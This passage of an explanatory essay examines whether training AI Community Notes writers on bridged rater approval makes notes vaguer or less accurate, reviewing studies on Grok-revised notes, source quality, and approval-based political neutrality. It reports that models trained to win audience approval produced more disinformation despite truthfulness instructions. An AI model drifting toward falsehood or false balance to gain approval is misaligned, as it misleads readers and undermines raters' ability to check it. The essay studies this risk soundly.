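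In the example, a writer of plain notes would publish about three a day and a writer of vague notes could publish 150, assuming none of their notes were rated "not helpful". The limit usefully stops AI writers from flooding volunteers with poor notes, but it doesn't distinguish a poor note from a true one that people refuse to accept.

### Does this happen in practice?

The drift towards vagueness is inferred from the incentives. No published study appears to have measured whether training on bridged ratings makes notes less specific or less accurate, but two recent studies test parts of the argument.

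El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over an audience of 20 invented people, played by another language model. The audience chose between two messages, and the researchers trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, disinformation in election messages rose from 5.7% to about 7% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the other. In social media posts, it rose from 1.7% to between 4.0% and 4.8% for the first model, but fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6% for the second.

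Training on approval can therefore increase falsehood even when nobody intends it, but it doesn't always. El and Zou rewarded majority preference, not agreement between opposed groups. The effect might be smaller under RLCF, because bridging should block falsehoods that a majority would reward but that please only one side.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied X's own ratings. Since February 2026, X has let contributors suggest changes to some notes drafted by Grok, and Grok then revises the notes. The study covered 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement.

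Revisions that addressed a challenge to the draft's main claim raised the note intercept by an average of 0.085, after adjusting for its starting level and the number of suggestions. Edits to wording and format raised it about as much (0.081). If agreement mainly rewarded softer wording, the changes of substance should have helped little. Suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller gains.

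These results are evidence that revision didn't simply make the notes vaguer, but they rest on only 285 revisions, and De and colleagues measured helpfulness, not accuracy or specificity. Revising a draft after a challenge can mean correcting its main claim or dropping it, and either change might raise the score. Very few of these notes reached the public. Raters found 1.8% of them helpful, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes, partly because the typical collaborative note had only five raters.

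Data from the Community Writer may already allow a better test. When both models produce an acceptable note, it normally submits CN Grok's, but on a random 10% of posts it could also submit Grok 4.20's. Experts could grade these pairs for accuracy and for how much of the disputed claim each note answers, without knowing which model wrote which. Since both notes address the same post, a consistent difference in grades would show how the two models differ, though their different instructions could also contribute. Grading a separate sample of drafts that the filters blocked would show whether the filters remove accurate notes on divisive subjects.

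### When agreement rewards better notes

There is also a good case that this kind of reward can improve notes. An accurate note may fail because it sounds hostile or cites a source that half the raters distrust. A model that learns to write calmly and find better evidence would win more agreement without removing any content. In the invented example, a specific, well-sourced and neutral note that won 35% of the time would eventually displace the vague one, but slowly, because its advantage in each round would be small. The outcome depends on whether such a note exists for the subject and whether the model finds it.

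Some of the evidence that the AI notes were better sourced doesn't depend on raters' opinions. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in a database that rates news sources, and found that the AI notes cited more reliable ones on average. Human notes linked to X itself 18.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% for AI notes. The AI notes were also longer (36 words compared with 27), so their length doesn't suggest that they avoided detail. But the model that wrote them had not been trained on ratings, so these results don't show what such training would do.

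Wu and colleagues gave language models the sources that human contributors had used for published health notes. GPT-4.1's notes were relevant and faithful to those sources 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the humans' notes. GPT-4.1 also judged the notes and may have favoured its own style, but models from other companies scored about as well. AI writers could make published health notes easier to verify.

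AI notes have also done better than human notes on politics. The R Street Institute found that, between September 2025 and March 2026, 15.8% of AI-written political notes were rated well enough to be published, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones. About 18% of all human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and X does not display such notes. If the share is similar for political notes, excluding them would raise the human figure only to about 7%. These results are evidence against the idea that AI writers succeed only by avoiding politics. However, AI writers might still choose easier political claims, and the study measured whether notes were published, not whether they were accurate.

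However, greater reliance on AI writers could weaken the raters' role as a check. If a rater asks Grok whether a note by Grok is right, the answer may repeat the note's error. Some contributors already use Grok as a source. In Li and Bakker's study, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to its answers.

### Scoring answers by partisan approval

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans, including members of both parties, rate the slant of the answers. Raters perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and raters saw less slant in them.

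Ambivalence is often appropriate for questions about values, which made up most of the test, but it could produce false balance on a settled factual question. Westwood and his colleagues caution that perceived slant is only one of several standards for judging political answers.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, go further and define neutrality by approval. They consider an answer ideal if no other answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's and if, among the answers that meet this condition, it has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. They tested the definition with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues such as abortion and gun control, grouping people by their position on each issue rather than by party.

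The answers that most often came closest to the ideal gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval ratings for these answers differed by less than five percentage points. People approved of these answers almost as much as they approved of answers that took their own side, so a chatbot may not have to flatter its users to retain them.

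Stray and colleagues deliberately limited their definition to questions about values. They asked about support for carbon taxes, for example, and not about whether climate change is occurring. Giving each side one paragraph on the second question would be false balance.

Approval from both parties does not prove that an answer is accurate, because an answer can be wrong without favoring either party. If a chatbot repeated the public's mistaken average guess that foreign aid takes up about a quarter of the US federal budget, many Republicans and Democrats might approve, and the answer would show no partisan slant. Conversely, a true answer could look slanted if it embarrassed one party.

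Asking people to rate accuracy instead of approval may not help much. Stray and colleagues found that ratings of approval, fairness and bias were so closely correlated that they seemed to measure one underlying attitude. They cite earlier research on news in which accuracy ratings behaved the same way. Someone who dislikes an answer may mark it down on every scale.

Wu and colleagues score a note's helpfulness only after it has passed their checks on its sources, so popularity can't make up for failing them. A developer could treat chatbot answers the same way, first rejecting those that conflict with a reference standard and then using approval from both sides to choose among the rest. Suppose 55% of each party approved of a plain true answer and 80% approved of a false one. The false answer would be rejected for conflicting with the standard before approval was considered. This works only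 when a reference standard exists, and there often isn't one in the first hours of a news story.
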